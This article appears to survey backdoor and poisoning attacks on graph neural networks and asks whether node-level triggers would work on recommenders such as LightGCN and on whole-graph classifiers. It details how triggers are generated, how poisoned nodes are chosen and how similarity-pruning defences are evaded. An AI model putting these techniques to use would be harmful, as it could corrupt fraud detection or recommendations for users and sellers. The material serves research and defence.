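# Backdoor attacks on graph neural networks for recommendation and whole-graph classification

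## Graph neural networks, three prediction tasks and backdoors

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, which consists of nodes, the edges between them and, usually, some numbers that describe each node. Bank transactions, molecules and an online shop's purchase records can all be represented as graphs, so GNNs are used in fraud detection, drug research and recommendation. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a network during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The network behaves normally on all other inputs.

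Much of the research on graph backdoors deals with single nodes, where the attacker wants one account, or one paper in a citation network, to receive a false label. Recommenders and whole-graph classifiers compute node vectors much as node classifiers do, but they use those vectors differently in the final step, so an attacker has to make sure the trigger's effect survives that step.

### Message passing

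Each layer of a GNN performs one round of message passing: every node collects the vectors of its neighbours and combines them with its own. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, write the general rule as

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\})\big)$$

where $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node v after k rounds and N(v) is the set of its neighbours. Models differ mainly in what they put in for the two functions.

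An example graph has five nodes and the edges A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D and D–E, which form a triangle with a tail. Each node holds one number instead of a vector, starting with 12 at E and 0 everywhere else. Each round replaces every node's number with the average over that node and its neighbours.

| Node | Neighbours | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
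| B | A, C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | A, B, D | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | C, E | 0 | 4 | 3.33 |
| E | D | 12 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose nodes A and B are each linked to C, C is linked to D, and D to E. E starts at 12 and the others at 0, and in each round every node takes the average of its own value and its neighbors' values. In the first round, D averages its own 0 with C's 0 and E's 12 and gets 4. In the second, C averages three zeros and D's 4 and gets 1. A and B are still at 0 after two rounds because they are three steps from E. A network with k layers brings each node information from at most k steps away. This also limits an attacker's trigger, so in a two-layer network a false node at E can affect D and C but not A or B.

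Real models use vectors with dozens of entries or more, and most do more than average the vectors of neighboring nodes. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the most popular designs, each layer computes $H^{(k)} = \sigma(\tilde{A}H^{(k-1)}W^{(k)})$. Here H stacks all the node vectors, $\tilde{A}$ is a rescaled table of which nodes share an edge, W is a matrix of weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts W to make the outputs match the labels in the training data, regardless of who supplied them.

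### A label, a label for the whole graph, a score

In node classification, a classifier uses each node's final vector to assign it a label. If the rule in the example is "flag everything above 2", the network flags D and E. The data are typically one large graph in which only some nodes have labels. Dai and colleagues distinguish a transductive setting, where the nodes to predict are already in the graph during training, from an inductive setting, where the model has not seen those nodes during training.

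Graph classification uses many separate graphs, each with one label, such as molecules labelled as toxic or non-toxic. A step called the readout, or pooling, first combines the node vectors into a single vector. A mean readout turns the last column of the table into 1.87, a sum into 9.33 and a maximum into 5. The classifier then uses only this combined vector.

A recommender scores each pair of a user and an item. Its graph has users on one side, items on the other and an edge for every purchase, click or visit. After message passing, the model computes each score by comparing the user's vector with the item's, then recommends the items with the highest scores to that user.

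### LightGCN and the BPR loss

The recommender that matters most for the attacks is LightGCN. He, Li and colleagues (2020), in *LightGCN*, started from a difference between recommendation and the tasks for which the GCN was designed. A paper in a citation network comes with the words of its title and abstract. A user in a purchase graph comes with an ID and nothing else, so the weight matrices and nonlinear functions have no real features to work on. When He and colleagues removed both from an earlier recommender, NGCF, its recall on Gowalla, a dataset of location check-ins, rose from 0.1547 to 0.1742. (Recall here is the share of a user's held-out items that appear among the top 20.) LightGCN keeps the aggregation and drops nearly everything else:

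$$e_u^{(k+1)} = \sum_{i \in N_u} \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|\,|N_i|}}\; e_i^{(k)}, \qquad e_i^{(k+1)} = \sum_{u \in N_i} \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_i|\,|N_u|}}\; e_u^{(k)}$$

$N_u$ is the set of items that user u has interacted with, and $N_i$ is the set of users who have interacted with item i. The weight of each neighbour's vector is therefore 1 over the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees (a node's degree is its number of edges). A node's final vector is the average of its vectors from all layers, including its starting vector, and the score of a user-item pair is the inner product $\hat{y}_{ui} = e_u^T e_i$.

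For example, suppose user 1 has bought items P and Q, and user 2 has bought Q and R. P and R have one buyer each and Q has two, so the edge between user 1 and P weighs 1/√2, or 0.71, and the edge between user 1 and Q weighs 1/√4, or 0.5. Let the starting vectors be (1, 0) for user 1 and P, (0, 1) for user 2 and R, and (1, 1) for Q. After one layer, user 1's vector is 0.71 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1) = (1.21, 0.5), and its average with the starting vector is (1.10, 0.25). The same steps give (0.75, 0.75) for Q and (0, 0.85) for R. User 1's score is then 1.02 for Q and 0.21 for R. The score for R was 0 before message passing, and it rose because the purchase of Q made the second component of user 1's vector nonzero.

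With two layers, users also influence each other through the items they share. He and colleagues work out how strongly a user v pulls on a user u:

$$c_{v \to u} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|\,|N_v|}} \sum_{i \in N_u \cap N_v} \frac{1}{|N_i|}$$

Between the two users above, the pull is 1/√4 × 1/2, or 0.25. It grows with the number of shared items and shrinks when those items are popular or when v has interacted with many items. A fake user with purchases all over the catalogue therefore has little pull through any one of them.

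LightGCN trains only the starting vectors. The model is transductive because a user who arrives after training has no such vector, so an attacker whose trigger is a new user must somehow supply one. In the original comparison, LightGCN's recall was about 16% higher than NGCF's on average over three datasets. That result has held up reasonably well, as Kapralova, Pantea and Blahovici (2023) reproduced the findings and tried the model on further datasets.

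What the training should reward is less obvious than in classification, because records of clicks and purchases contain only positive cases. A user who has not bought an item may dislike it or may never have come across it. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, describe what goes wrong if one simply trains a model to output 1 for observed pairs and 0 for the rest. All the items that the model will later have to rank went into training as zeros, so a model flexible enough to fit the data exactly would give every one of them a 0. Their remedy, Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR), works on triples (u, i, j), where user u has interacted with item i and has not interacted with item j. The loss is small when i scores above j:

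$$L_{BPR} = -\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma(\hat{y}_{ui} - \hat{y}_{uj}) + \lambda \lVert\Theta\rVert^2$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the λ term keeps the trained parameters Θ small. For user 1, the observed item Q scores 0.80 higher than the unobserved item R, so the pair adds 0.37 to the loss. The pair would add 0.69 if the scores were equal and 1.17 if R scored 0.80 higher than Q. Apart from the λ term, the loss depends only on differences between scores, so training determines the order of items for each user but not the absolute level of the scores. An attacker who wants to promote an item has to change that order.

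### What counts as a backdoor

Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of the field, put the definition into two equations. For an input x with the correct label y, a trigger Δ and the attacker's target class $y_t$:

$$\text{GNN}(x + \Delta) = y_t, \qquad \text{GNN}(x) = y$$

The attacker usually inserts the trigger into a fraction of the training examples (the poisoning rate) and changes their labels to the target class. Training on the mixture of poisoned and clean examples teaches the model to associate the trigger with that class. When the attacker later inserts the trigger into an input, the model returns the target class.

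A backdoored model needs to behave normally on clean inputs because a defender who tests it on clean validation data would notice a large loss of accuracy and might never deploy it (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021, *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*).

Each requirement has its own measure. Suppose a classifier of social-network accounts is tested on 200 graphs, 100 around fake accounts and 100 around genuine ones, and the attacker's target label is "genuine". An unpoisoned model labels 180 correctly, or 90%. The backdoored model labels 176 of the same graphs correctly when they contain no trigger, so its clean accuracy is 88% and the clean accuracy drop is two percentage points. (Zhang and colleagues reserve "clean accuracy" for the unpoisoned model and call the 88% "backdoor accuracy".) The attacker then inserts the trigger in the 100 graphs around fake accounts. The model labels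 85 of them "genuine", so the attack success rate (ASR) is 85%. This rate excludes the graphs around genuine accounts because "genuine" is already their correct label.

An ASR is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a model with no backdoor also mislabels some fake accounts. On Zhang and colleagues' Twitter data, a clean model tested without triggers assigned the target class to 19% of the graphs from the other class. The rate was 28% with the trigger only in the training graphs, 24% with it only in the test graphs, and 82% with it in both. On their Bitcoin data the four rates were 40%, 45%, 51% and 78%, so a good part of the 78% is ordinary error. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small rises when only one set had the trigger to a general loss of accuracy.

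A recommender has no target class, so *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) restates the definition of a backdoor for a target user and a target item. Once the attacker has inserted the trigger, the model scores that pair high enough to rank the item ahead of others, and without the trigger it recommends as usual. The attack succeeds when target items appear in target users' recommendation lists, and a measure of recommendation quality such as recall takes the place of clean accuracy.

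The one-sided cases in the Twitter experiment correspond roughly to two older kinds of attack. An adversarial perturbation, or evasion attack, changes the input at test time without changing the trained model. The attacker searches for a few edges to add or delete until the model errs, and must repeat the search for each new graph. Zhang and colleagues name this as the main difference from their backdoor, which uses the same trigger on every graph and requires no knowledge of the victim's model. The difference is smaller for several later backdoor attacks, which use a trained generator to compute an adaptive trigger for each input. These triggers closely resemble adversarial perturbations, but the backdoor attacker has also tampered with the training.

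An ordinary poisoning attack tampers with training and needs no further action from the attacker, whereas a backdoor stays dormant until the attacker inserts the trigger. Dai and colleagues cite two poisoning attacks: NIPA, which injects a small number of labelled fake nodes to lower a model's overall accuracy, and Nettack, which alters the training graph so that the model misclassifies particular nodes. The equivalent for recommenders is the shilling attack, in which fake users interact with an item to promote it. This takes effect as soon as the recommender trains on the fake data, and anyone who monitors the recommendations can see the effect from then on.

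In the transductive setting, where the training graph already contains the users the system will serve, backdoors are harder to distinguish from shilling because an attacker can leave the fake nodes in place. Whether an attack on a recommender counts as a backdoor depends on whether something is added after training.

### Where the question comes from

*HeteroBA* (Gao and Zhao, 2025) attacks node classification on heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of node or edge, by inserting new nodes as triggers. Its conclusion lists recommendation systems and graph classification as possible extensions. Recommendation is a natural extension because a user-item graph is a simple heterogeneous graph.

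However, the remark is not quite accurate about what was still missing in 2025. Zhang and colleagues had circulated their attack on graph classification in 2020, and Gao and Zhao cite it. The survey by Yang and colleagues lists more than ten attacks at the level of the whole graph. Li and colleagues presented their attack on recommenders in the same year as HeteroBA and described it as the first of its kind, to the best of their knowledge. HeteroBA's conclusion leaves open the narrower question of whether a trigger built for typed nodes and edges would also work for these tasks.

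*HeteroHBA* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, December 2025), a follow-up from the same group, still addresses only node classification, and it proposes future work on an attack that withstands defences which perturb edges. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (October 2025) describes existing graph backdoors as specific to either node-level or graph-level prediction and lists a backdoor that works across tasks as a direction for future research.

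In graph classification, the difficulty for an attacker is that the other nodes can dilute the trigger's effect. Suppose that E in the five-node example is the attacker's node and D is the victim. After two rounds, D has the value 3.33, which a node classifier uses directly, while the mean readout for the whole graph is 1.87. Attaching 45 more nodes to A, all with the value 0, leaves D at 3.33 but lowers the mean over the 50 nodes to 0.19. A sum readout would stay at 9.33 and a maximum readout at 5, but in a real graph the other 45 nodes would have their own values, which could change the sum or exceed the maximum. An attacker can compensate with a larger or more distinctive trigger, but either change makes the trigger easier to find.

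Recommendation models are difficult to backdoor because they rank items instead of assigning labels. The target class in HeteroBA's three-class test datasets has to outscore only two others, whereas a target item in the Gowalla dataset must outscore nearly all of the 40,981 items to reach a given user's top 20. Each score depends on a user vector and an item vector, and Li and colleagues argue that the trigger must therefore act on the target user and the target item at the same time, whereas earlier graph backdoors had to act on only one node or one graph. Message passing also spreads the false edges' influence to nearby users and items, so a trigger strong enough to raise the target item's rank can worsen recommendations for users the attacker wasn't targeting.

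## Triggers tested on nodes and links

Two years before HeteroBA, *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) named recommendation and graph classification as the next tasks for its attack, UGBA. Later attacks on nodes regularly use UGBA as a baseline, so it is a sensible starting point for asking which parts of an attack would work on other tasks.

### UGBA

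The attacker in this setting can read the training graph, attach nodes to it and change some labels, but does not know which architecture the victim will train. One of the two weaknesses Dai and colleagues saw in earlier attacks is that they need many poisoned nodes. On OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers in 40 subject areas, Zhang and colleagues' random subgraphs had an attack success rate of 0.06% with 80 poisoned nodes and needed 2,400 to reach 75.5%. GTA, an earlier attack whose generator fits a trigger to each input, reached 37.4% with 80.

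The other weakness of the earlier triggers is that they stand out. They link nodes that have little in common, whereas papers mostly cite papers with similar features. With 2,400 poisoned nodes, deleting the 10% of edges with the least similar endpoints cut GTA's ASR from 94.8% to 1.4%.

To get by with fewer poisoned nodes, the UGBA attacker selects them. The attacker first trains a GCN on the true labels and takes its node vectors. For every class except the target class, K-means clustering then sorts the nodes into groups with similar vectors. A node near the centre of its group is typical of many others, so a trigger that works there should work on them too. But a typical node may also have many neighbours, and a false label on it would damage predictions all around it. The score for a node v in a group with centre $h_c$ therefore has two terms:

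$$m(v) = \lVert h_v - h_c \rVert_2 + \lambda \cdot \text{deg}(v)$$

With λ = 0.1, a node at distance 0.5 from the centre with 3 edges scores 0.8, and a node at distance 0.2 with 30 edges scores 3.2. The first node is the better choice, so the attacker should choose the nodes with the lowest scores. In both the method section and the appendix, the paper instead chooses those with the highest, which would favour atypical nodes with many edges. This is probably an error in the write-up, but it matters to anyone who reimplements the attack. On OGB-arxiv, the budget was 160 nodes, or about four for each of the 39 other classes.

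The generator is a small two-layer network that receives only the features $x_v$ of the node under attack:

$$h = \text{MLP}(x_v), \qquad X_g = W_f h, \qquad A_g = W_a h$$

$X_g$ holds the features of the trigger nodes and $A_g$ the edges among them. On OGB-arxiv, where each node has 128 features, a three-node trigger has a 3 × 128 table of features and a 3 × 3 table of edges. An edge either exists or does not, so the forward computation rounds $A_g$ to zeros and ones. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training uses the unrounded values to compute gradients. The attacker then links the trigger to node v and, in the training graph, changes v's label to the target class.

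A second loss keeps the trigger from standing out. For each edge inside the trigger, and for the edge that attaches it, the generator pays a penalty if the cosine similarity of the two endpoints is below a threshold T:

$$L_c = \sum_{v} \sum_{(j,k)} \max\big(0,\ T - \text{sim}(j,k)\big)$$

The similarity threshold T was 0.8 on OGB-arxiv, where real neighbours are very similar, and 0.5 on the other three datasets. At T = 0.8, an edge with similarity 0.6 adds a penalty of 0.2 and an edge with similarity 0.85 adds none, so the generator can avoid the penalty without making trigger nodes exact copies of their host.

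What remains is to make the trigger work on a model that does not exist yet. The attacker trains a surrogate model, again a GCN, on the poisoned graph, and trains the generator against that surrogate. Each depends on the other, which gives a two-level problem. With $g_v$ for the trigger of node v, the lower level is the victim's training as the attacker imagines it:

$$\theta_s^* = \arg\min_{\theta_s} \sum_{v \in V_L} \ell(f_s(v), y_v) + \sum_{v \in V_P} \ell(f_s(v + g_v), y_t)$$

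$V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes and $V_P$ the set of poisoned ones. The upper level trains the generator:

$$\min_{\theta_g} \sum_{v \in V} \ell(f_{s}(v + g_v), y_t) + \beta L_c$$

The upper-level sum covers all nodes, although the attacker poisons only a few, because the trigger must later work on unseen nodes. Solving the lower level exactly at every step would take too long, so the attack trains the surrogate for five steps and then the generator for one, and the gradient omits the generator's effect on the surrogate's training. The whole procedure took 42 seconds for OGB-arxiv on one graphics card.

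With 160 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv, UGBA had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.6%, against 75.0% for GTA. Clean accuracy under UGBA was 64.1%, compared with 65.5% for an unpoisoned model. When the defender deleted the edges between the least similar nodes and discarded those nodes' labels, UGBA's ASR was still 91.0%, while GTA's fell to 0.03%. These figures are averages over three victim architectures (GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT). Only one of these matches the attacker's surrogate model, so the results are decent evidence that the attacker doesn't need to know the victim model. GraphSAGE was the most resistant to UGBA, with an ASR of 84.6% under the same defence.

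On OGB-arxiv, a single trigger node gave an attack success rate of 83.0%, and 65.2% under the stronger defence. Two nodes raised these rates to 98.9% and 94.0%, and larger triggers added little.

Nearly every part of UGBA uses node features. The generator takes them as input, the trigger nodes have them, and the similarity loss compares them. UGBA therefore assumes that every node has features and that those features mean the same thing throughout the graph. LightGCN breaks the first assumption because its users have only IDs. Heterogeneous graphs keep the first assumption but relax the second, so they are a useful intermediate case between UGBA's setting and LightGCN's.

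### HeteroBA and the role of node types

Gao and Zhao divide the node types of a heterogeneous graph by their role in the attack. The model classifies nodes of the primary type, and the attacker inserts new nodes of the trigger type. Auxiliary types are two steps from a primary node, through a trigger-type node. DBLP, a database of computer science publications, has authors, papers, terms and conferences. If the model classifies authors, the attacker can invent a paper, list the victim as one of its authors, and link it to terms and a conference.

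A user-item graph has only two types of node, so one type has to fill two roles. If the trigger were a fake user, items would be both the victims and the auxiliary nodes.

The attacker creates features for the new nodes without a generator, sampling each feature from the values it takes in existing trigger-type nodes that neighbour primary nodes outside the target class. For a yes-or-no feature, if these nodes are papers and 30% of them contain a certain word, each new paper contains it with probability 0.3. For continuous features, the attacker first smooths the observed values into a distribution. Sampling the features one at a time loses any correlation between them, so a new paper can combine words that no real paper would.

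Gao and Zhao also propose a stealthiness score. On ACM, a network of papers, authors and fields, HeteroBA scores up to 0.86 and UGBA at most 0.23. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the score measures the same properties that HeteroBA copies. Half of the score measures how well the new nodes match real ones on each feature separately, and the other half compares their average number of edges.

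The attack's success depends mostly on which edges the attacker adds. The candidates for connection are auxiliary nodes two steps from real members of the target class, so the new node links the victim to the surroundings of that class. The new node gets as many links to each auxiliary type as real nodes of the trigger type have on average. To rank the candidates, the attacker trains a surrogate model, SimpleHGN, which gives every edge an attention weight that measures how much one node's vector contributes to the update of another's.

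The attention-based strategy scores each candidate by multiplying the attention weights along each two-step path from it to a target-class node, then adding the products. A candidate with one path of weights 0.5 and 0.4 and another of 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23. The clustering-based strategy doesn't use attention. It ranks highest the candidates whose vectors are most similar, on average, to those of all the other candidates.

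The attacker poisons 5% of the primary nodes, with one new node for each. On ACM, with invented authors as triggers, the clustering strategy had an ASR of at least 95.7% for all three victim models and all three target classes. The attention strategy did about as well on HGT, a transformer for heterogeneous graphs, and on SimpleHGN. On HAN it reached only 37.5% to 78.6%. (The running text credits it with 100% on HAN, which the paper's own table contradicts.)

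The results depend heavily on the trigger type. When the new nodes were fields instead of authors, the clustering strategy fell to 8.3% on HAN for one target class. Random edges were sometimes good enough, and for one class on HGT they reached 98.5%, higher than both strategies. On DBLP with HAN, however, random edges gave only 15.8% to 21.7%, compared with 55.3% to 78.5% for the two strategies.

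### What happens when UGBA is moved as it stands

HeteroBA's experiments include a direct test of naive transfer. Gao and Zhao converted each heterogeneous graph into one without types, ran UGBA on it, and converted the result back, with random types for the new nodes and edges. The ASR on ACM then depended almost entirely on the victim:

| Victim model on ACM | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
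| HAN | 6.6% | 97.8% | 5.0% |
| HGT | 98.7% | 98.5% | 94.7% |
| SimpleHGN | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 97.8% for HAN and class 1 is doubtful. The paper's appendix repeats the baseline next to the results for field triggers and gives 11.8% instead, while the other entries barely change. If the lower figure is right, the transferred attack fails on HAN for every class. On DBLP it failed on all three models, and its best result was 17.9%.

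HAN's design may be the reason. It collects information only along metapaths, fixed sequences of types such as paper–author–paper (two papers by the same author). A new node with a random type may not lie on any metapath, in which case its features never reach the victim. HGT and SimpleHGN don't have this restriction because they pass messages along every edge. This doesn't explain the results on DBLP, however.

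In *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) transferred the same attack more carefully. They ran UGBA on a graph extracted along the most influential metapath, then inserted intermediate nodes of the proper types between the trigger nodes. Against HAN on ACM, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.7%, which fits the explanation above. Averaged over six victim models, however, the ASR was 47.9% on ACM, 38.3% on the film database IMDB and 6.8% on DBLP.

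The budget is part of the problem. Chen and colleagues limited new nodes and edges to 1% of those in the training set, and the intermediate nodes use up that budget while contributing little to the attack. Correct types are probably necessary for some models, but they are not sufficient.

Gao and colleagues tested an adapted UGBA against a defence that looks for unusual clusters among nodes of the same type. For SimpleHGN on the ACM dataset, the defence reduced the ASR from 100% (see the table above) to between 0.9% and 10.2%.

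### A relation as the trigger

Chen and colleagues' own attack, HGBA, uses a connection to one particular existing node as the trigger, instead of a subgraph. Suppose that node is a paper T with an author X, and the chosen metapath is paper–author–paper. To poison another paper, the attacker adds one edge that makes X an author of it and changes its label to the target class. The model learns that papers connected to T in this way belong to that class.

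The attacker chooses a trigger node and a metapath. For the trigger node, Chen and colleagues take the node with the lowest betweenness centrality, meaning that few of the shortest paths between other nodes run through it. They reason that a node at the edge of the network gives a cleaner signal. The results only partly support this, since some of the best-connected nodes did almost as well on ACM and DBLP. For the metapath, they train a stand-in model on each candidate and keep the metapath whose model classifies best. On ACM, the paper–author–paper metapath gave an F1 score of 89.1%, compared with 76.7% for the metapath linking papers that share a subject.

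After training, an attacker can get a false label for their own node by linking it to X. To attack someone else's node, the attacker creates a copy of T with the same features and connects the copy to the victim along the metapath. At the 1% budget, the two methods had average ASRs of 87.3% and 89.7% on ACM, 93.4% and 92.9% on DBLP, and 83.4% and 88.9% on IMDB. Their advantage over subgraph triggers was large on DBLP but nearly disappeared on IMDB, where a simple subgraph with random features drawn from a fitted distribution reached 88.8%.

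In a user-item graph, the corresponding metapath would be user–item–user, and an attacker could easily follow it by having a fake user buy something the target user has bought. But the copy of T works because it has T's features, and two LightGCN users with the same purchases still have separate starting vectors.

Chen and colleagues also tested the attack on whole graphs, using PROTEINS, a dataset of 1,113 proteins classified as enzymes or non-enzymes. Separate graphs share no node that could serve as T, so the researchers connected the three nodes with the lowest betweenness in each poisoned graph to each other. This keeps the preference for peripheral nodes but drops the relation to a known node, which was the attack's main idea. The ASR was 65.2% on a GCN, 73.6% on GIN and 62.5% on GraphSAGE. TRAP, an attack that picks its edges using the gradients of a surrogate model, did better on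 the GCN (77.8%) and worse on the other two. Clean models were only 70% to 72% accurate on this two-class task, so a sizable share of these successes may be ordinary classification errors.

Attackers often test a backdoor by attaching triggers to many test nodes at once, but neighbouring triggers can reinforce or disturb each other. When Chen and colleagues varied the share of test nodes with triggers from a single node to all of them, the ASR rose steadily for some combinations of attack and model and fell steadily for others. They therefore test one node at a time. Whole-graph classification avoids this problem because each test graph is separate. In a recommender, all users share one graph, so testing many target users at once could give misleading results in the same way.

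### Generated links in HeteroHBA

HeteroBA ranks the auxiliary nodes once for the entire graph, so all of its trigger nodes link to the same few top-ranked nodes. HeteroHBA, by Gao and colleagues, uses a trained generator again to vary the links. The attacker still starts from auxiliary nodes near the target class, but ranks them by saliency, which is how sensitive the surrogate's prediction is to each node. One network generates the trigger node's features from the victim's features. A second combines the victim's features, the trigger's features and random noise, scores every candidate against the result, and links the trigger node to the highest-scoring candidates. During training, random masking of scores and a penalty on similar sets of links make the generator less likely to repeat one pattern.

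HeteroHBA alternates between training the surrogate and the generator, as UGBA does, but drops the similarity constraint. Cosine similarity is unreliable when an edge joins nodes with different kinds of features, such as an author and a paper, so pruning dissimilar edges is also a poor defence here. HeteroHBA compares each trigger node with real nodes of the same type. It rescales the generated features to match the mean and standard deviation of the real ones, and a final adjustment brings the rest of the distribution closer.

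The attack success rate (ASR) was at least 82.7% in all 27 combinations of dataset, victim model and target class. A variant that links victims to existing nodes instead of adding new ones reached 99.8% to 100% on ACM with HGT and SimpleHGN, but its ASR on HAN ranged from 0.8% to 79.4%. New nodes therefore seem to help most on the models that are hardest to attack.

The comparisons with other attacks need more caution. Chen and colleagues report an ASR of 100% for HGBA against HAN on ACM, but Gao and colleagues got 1.5% to 41.0% when they reran it, depending on the target class. The two groups split the data and count the attacker's budget differently, and it is hard to tell how much of the gap this explains. Gao and colleagues' own results also differ between experiments for CGBA, an attack that changes only node features. Its ASR on DBLP was 89.9% to 95.4% in the HeteroBA experiments and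 11.3% to 53.1% in the HeteroHBA experiments.

One of the clean-accuracy figures for SimpleHGN on IMDB can't be right. For one target class, the backdoored model is listed as 24.7 percentage points more accurate than the clean model. The clean model's listed accuracy is 79.1%, so the backdoored model's would exceed 100%.

### A single node that makes two others look linked

Link prediction is closer to recommendation than any of these tasks, because the output is a score for a pair of nodes. Sun, Dai and Wu (2024), in *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks*, attacked four models of the graph auto-encoder family. The basic version computes a vector $z_i$ for every node with a two-layer GCN and estimates the probability of an edge as

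$$p(A_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(z_i^T z_j)$$

The logistic function σ takes the inner product of two node vectors, the same kind of score that LightGCN uses for a user and an item.

The trigger is one new node. Node features here are binary, and most record whether a paper contains a particular word. The attacker sets the trigger node's k rarest features to 1 and the rest to 0, which makes it unlike any real node, the opposite of UGBA's approach. To poison the training data, the attacker picks unlinked pairs of nodes with the fewest nonzero features combined, on the theory that these nodes will interfere least with the trigger's unusual features. The attacker then links the trigger node to both nodes in each pair and marks the pair as linked. Later, linking the trigger node to both nodes in any other unlinked pair should make the model predict a link between them. The attack requires no surrogate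 model or gradients.

Sun and colleagues define the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned pairs divided by the number of nodes, so a rate of 1% means 27 pairs on Cora, a citation network with 2,708 nodes. At that rate, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 88.2% and 99.9% across four datasets and four models. Accuracy on clean pairs, measured as the chance that a real edge scores higher than a missing one, fell by at most 0.6 percentage points and sometimes rose. At 0.2%, or about five pairs, the ASR for the basic model on Cora was 95.4%. An earlier attack, LB, which uses a dense subgraph as its trigger, reached 81.3% on that model at a rate of 10%. The results at 2% and 5% are less dependable because the rows for one dataset, CS, nearly duplicate those for another, CiteSeer.

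Some of the attack's success may come from the added links themselves rather than the backdoor. Two nodes with a common neighbour receive part of the same message, so their vectors move closer together in any GCN, poisoned or not. Isolating the backdoor's effect requires comparing the poisoned model with a clean model after the attacker has added the same links.

Making a model predict a link is also easier than getting an item into a ranked list. Sun and colleagues count a success whenever the model predicts a link for the target pair, regardless of its predictions for other pairs. Suppose a target item has a score of −1 for some user, a rival item has a score of 1, and the trigger raises both by 2. The target's probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73, which counts as a predicted link if the cut-off is 0.5. But the rival is still ahead with a score of 3, so the recommendation list hasn't changed.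 A trigger that moves the user's vector in a direction that raises scores generally can have this effect on thousands of items at once.

The number of competitors also makes it harder to push an item into the top 20 than to get a link predicted. The auto-encoders train on equal numbers of edges and non-edges, so a probability above 0.5 is fairly easy to reach. On Gowalla, an item that outscores 99.9% of the catalogue still ranks behind about 41 others and misses the top 20.

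The structure of a plain user-item graph is also an obstacle. Sun and colleagues' trigger node connects to both nodes in the pair, but in a user-item graph every edge joins a user to an item. A fake user can therefore interact with the target item but cannot link to the target user. The shortest path between the two users runs through an item that both have interacted with, so the trigger's influence travels further and weakens.

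### Which parts carry over

| Part of the attack | On nodes and links | Whole-graph classification | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | One large graph; the victim is a node or a pair of nodes | Does not survive: there are many separate graphs, and the victim is an entire graph | Survives: one shared graph, with a user-item pair as the victim |
| Trigger | One to three new nodes with chosen features, or a path to a known node | Survives in part: a subgraph still works as a pattern, but its effect must outlast the readout; separate graphs share no known node | Survives in part: a fake user can be the trigger, but has no features to design in an ID-only model |
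| Attachment | Edges from the trigger to the victim | Needs a new rule: no single node is the victim, so the attacker must choose a place in each graph | Needs a new rule: a fake user can link to the target item but only indirectly to the target user |
| Label change | Victim's label becomes the target class, or an unlinked pair becomes linked | Survives: the attacker changes the label of the graph | Class labels do not survive; a false interaction can take their place |
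| Loss | Raise the probability of the target class; UGBA and HeteroHBA train a generator against a surrogate | Survives, with a graph classifier as the surrogate | Needs replacing: the target item's score must rise relative to other items' scores |
| Success measure | Share of triggered nodes or pairs with the desired prediction | Survives, and triggers in separate test graphs cannot affect each other | Needs replacing: what counts is whether the target item enters the target user's list |

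## What the attacker can reach in each task

A trigger only works if the attacker can put it where the model will read it. This is easy for malware authors, who write the program that the classifier will examine. It is harder for a seller who wants to promote a product, because the recommender reads shoppers' purchase histories, which the seller can't edit.

| | Node classification | Graph classification | Recommendation |
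|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can alter in training | Links from fake accounts to real ones, and labels that come from user reports | Whole graphs and their labels, if users contribute them | Fake users and their interactions |
| What the attacker can alter at use | Links from fake accounts to the account under attack | The attacker's own graph, before submitting it | Fake users and their interactions, but not other people's histories |
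| Who bears the harm | People who deal with a mislabelled account, or its owner | People who rely on the label, such as fraud victims | Target users, rival sellers and the platform |

Zhang and colleagues assume that the developer of a graph classifier collects training graphs from users, some of whom the attacker controls. They also assume that the attacker can later insert the trigger in test graphs, such as the attacker's own. The attacker can easily plant false labels if contributors label their own graphs, but this is much harder if the developer's analysts check the labels.

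The assumption that attackers control their test graphs is also generous. Each graph in the Twitter data consists of one account, its followers and the accounts it follows. The trigger replaces the connections among randomly chosen accounts, many of which may belong to other people. In the Bitcoin data, an edge is a flow of money between two transactions, and nobody can delete a past payment. Malware fits the assumption better because its author controls all the code.

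For node classification, Dai and colleagues give the example of a social network that learns to spot malicious users from other users' reports. An attacker can file false reports and link fake accounts to a target, but can't change the links between existing accounts. On some networks the target must agree to the link. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes the Russian social network VK's friend recommender, which uses a graph that links two users only if they are mutual friends.

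In a recommender such as LightGCN, all users share one graph. A purchase adds an edge for message passing and training examples for the BPR loss. A fake purchase therefore changes the model's input immediately and also affects later training. Another user, who has done nothing unusual, then sees the resulting recommendation and cannot tell why the item is there. Yang and colleagues point out that false or harmful recommendations also damage the platform's reputation.

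### A fake user without a vector

LightGCN learns starting vectors only for the users and items in its training data, so a fake user that an attacker registers after training doesn't have one.

If the shop set the missing vector to zero, the trigger would do very little. If the fake user buys a target item that already has 24 buyers, the item then has 25 edges, and the weight of each real buyer's message falls by 2% (a factor of √(24/25), or 0.98). The fake user's message is zero in the first layer. In the second layer, the fake user passes on a mixture of the vectors of the items it has bought, but the attacker has planted nothing in those vectors.

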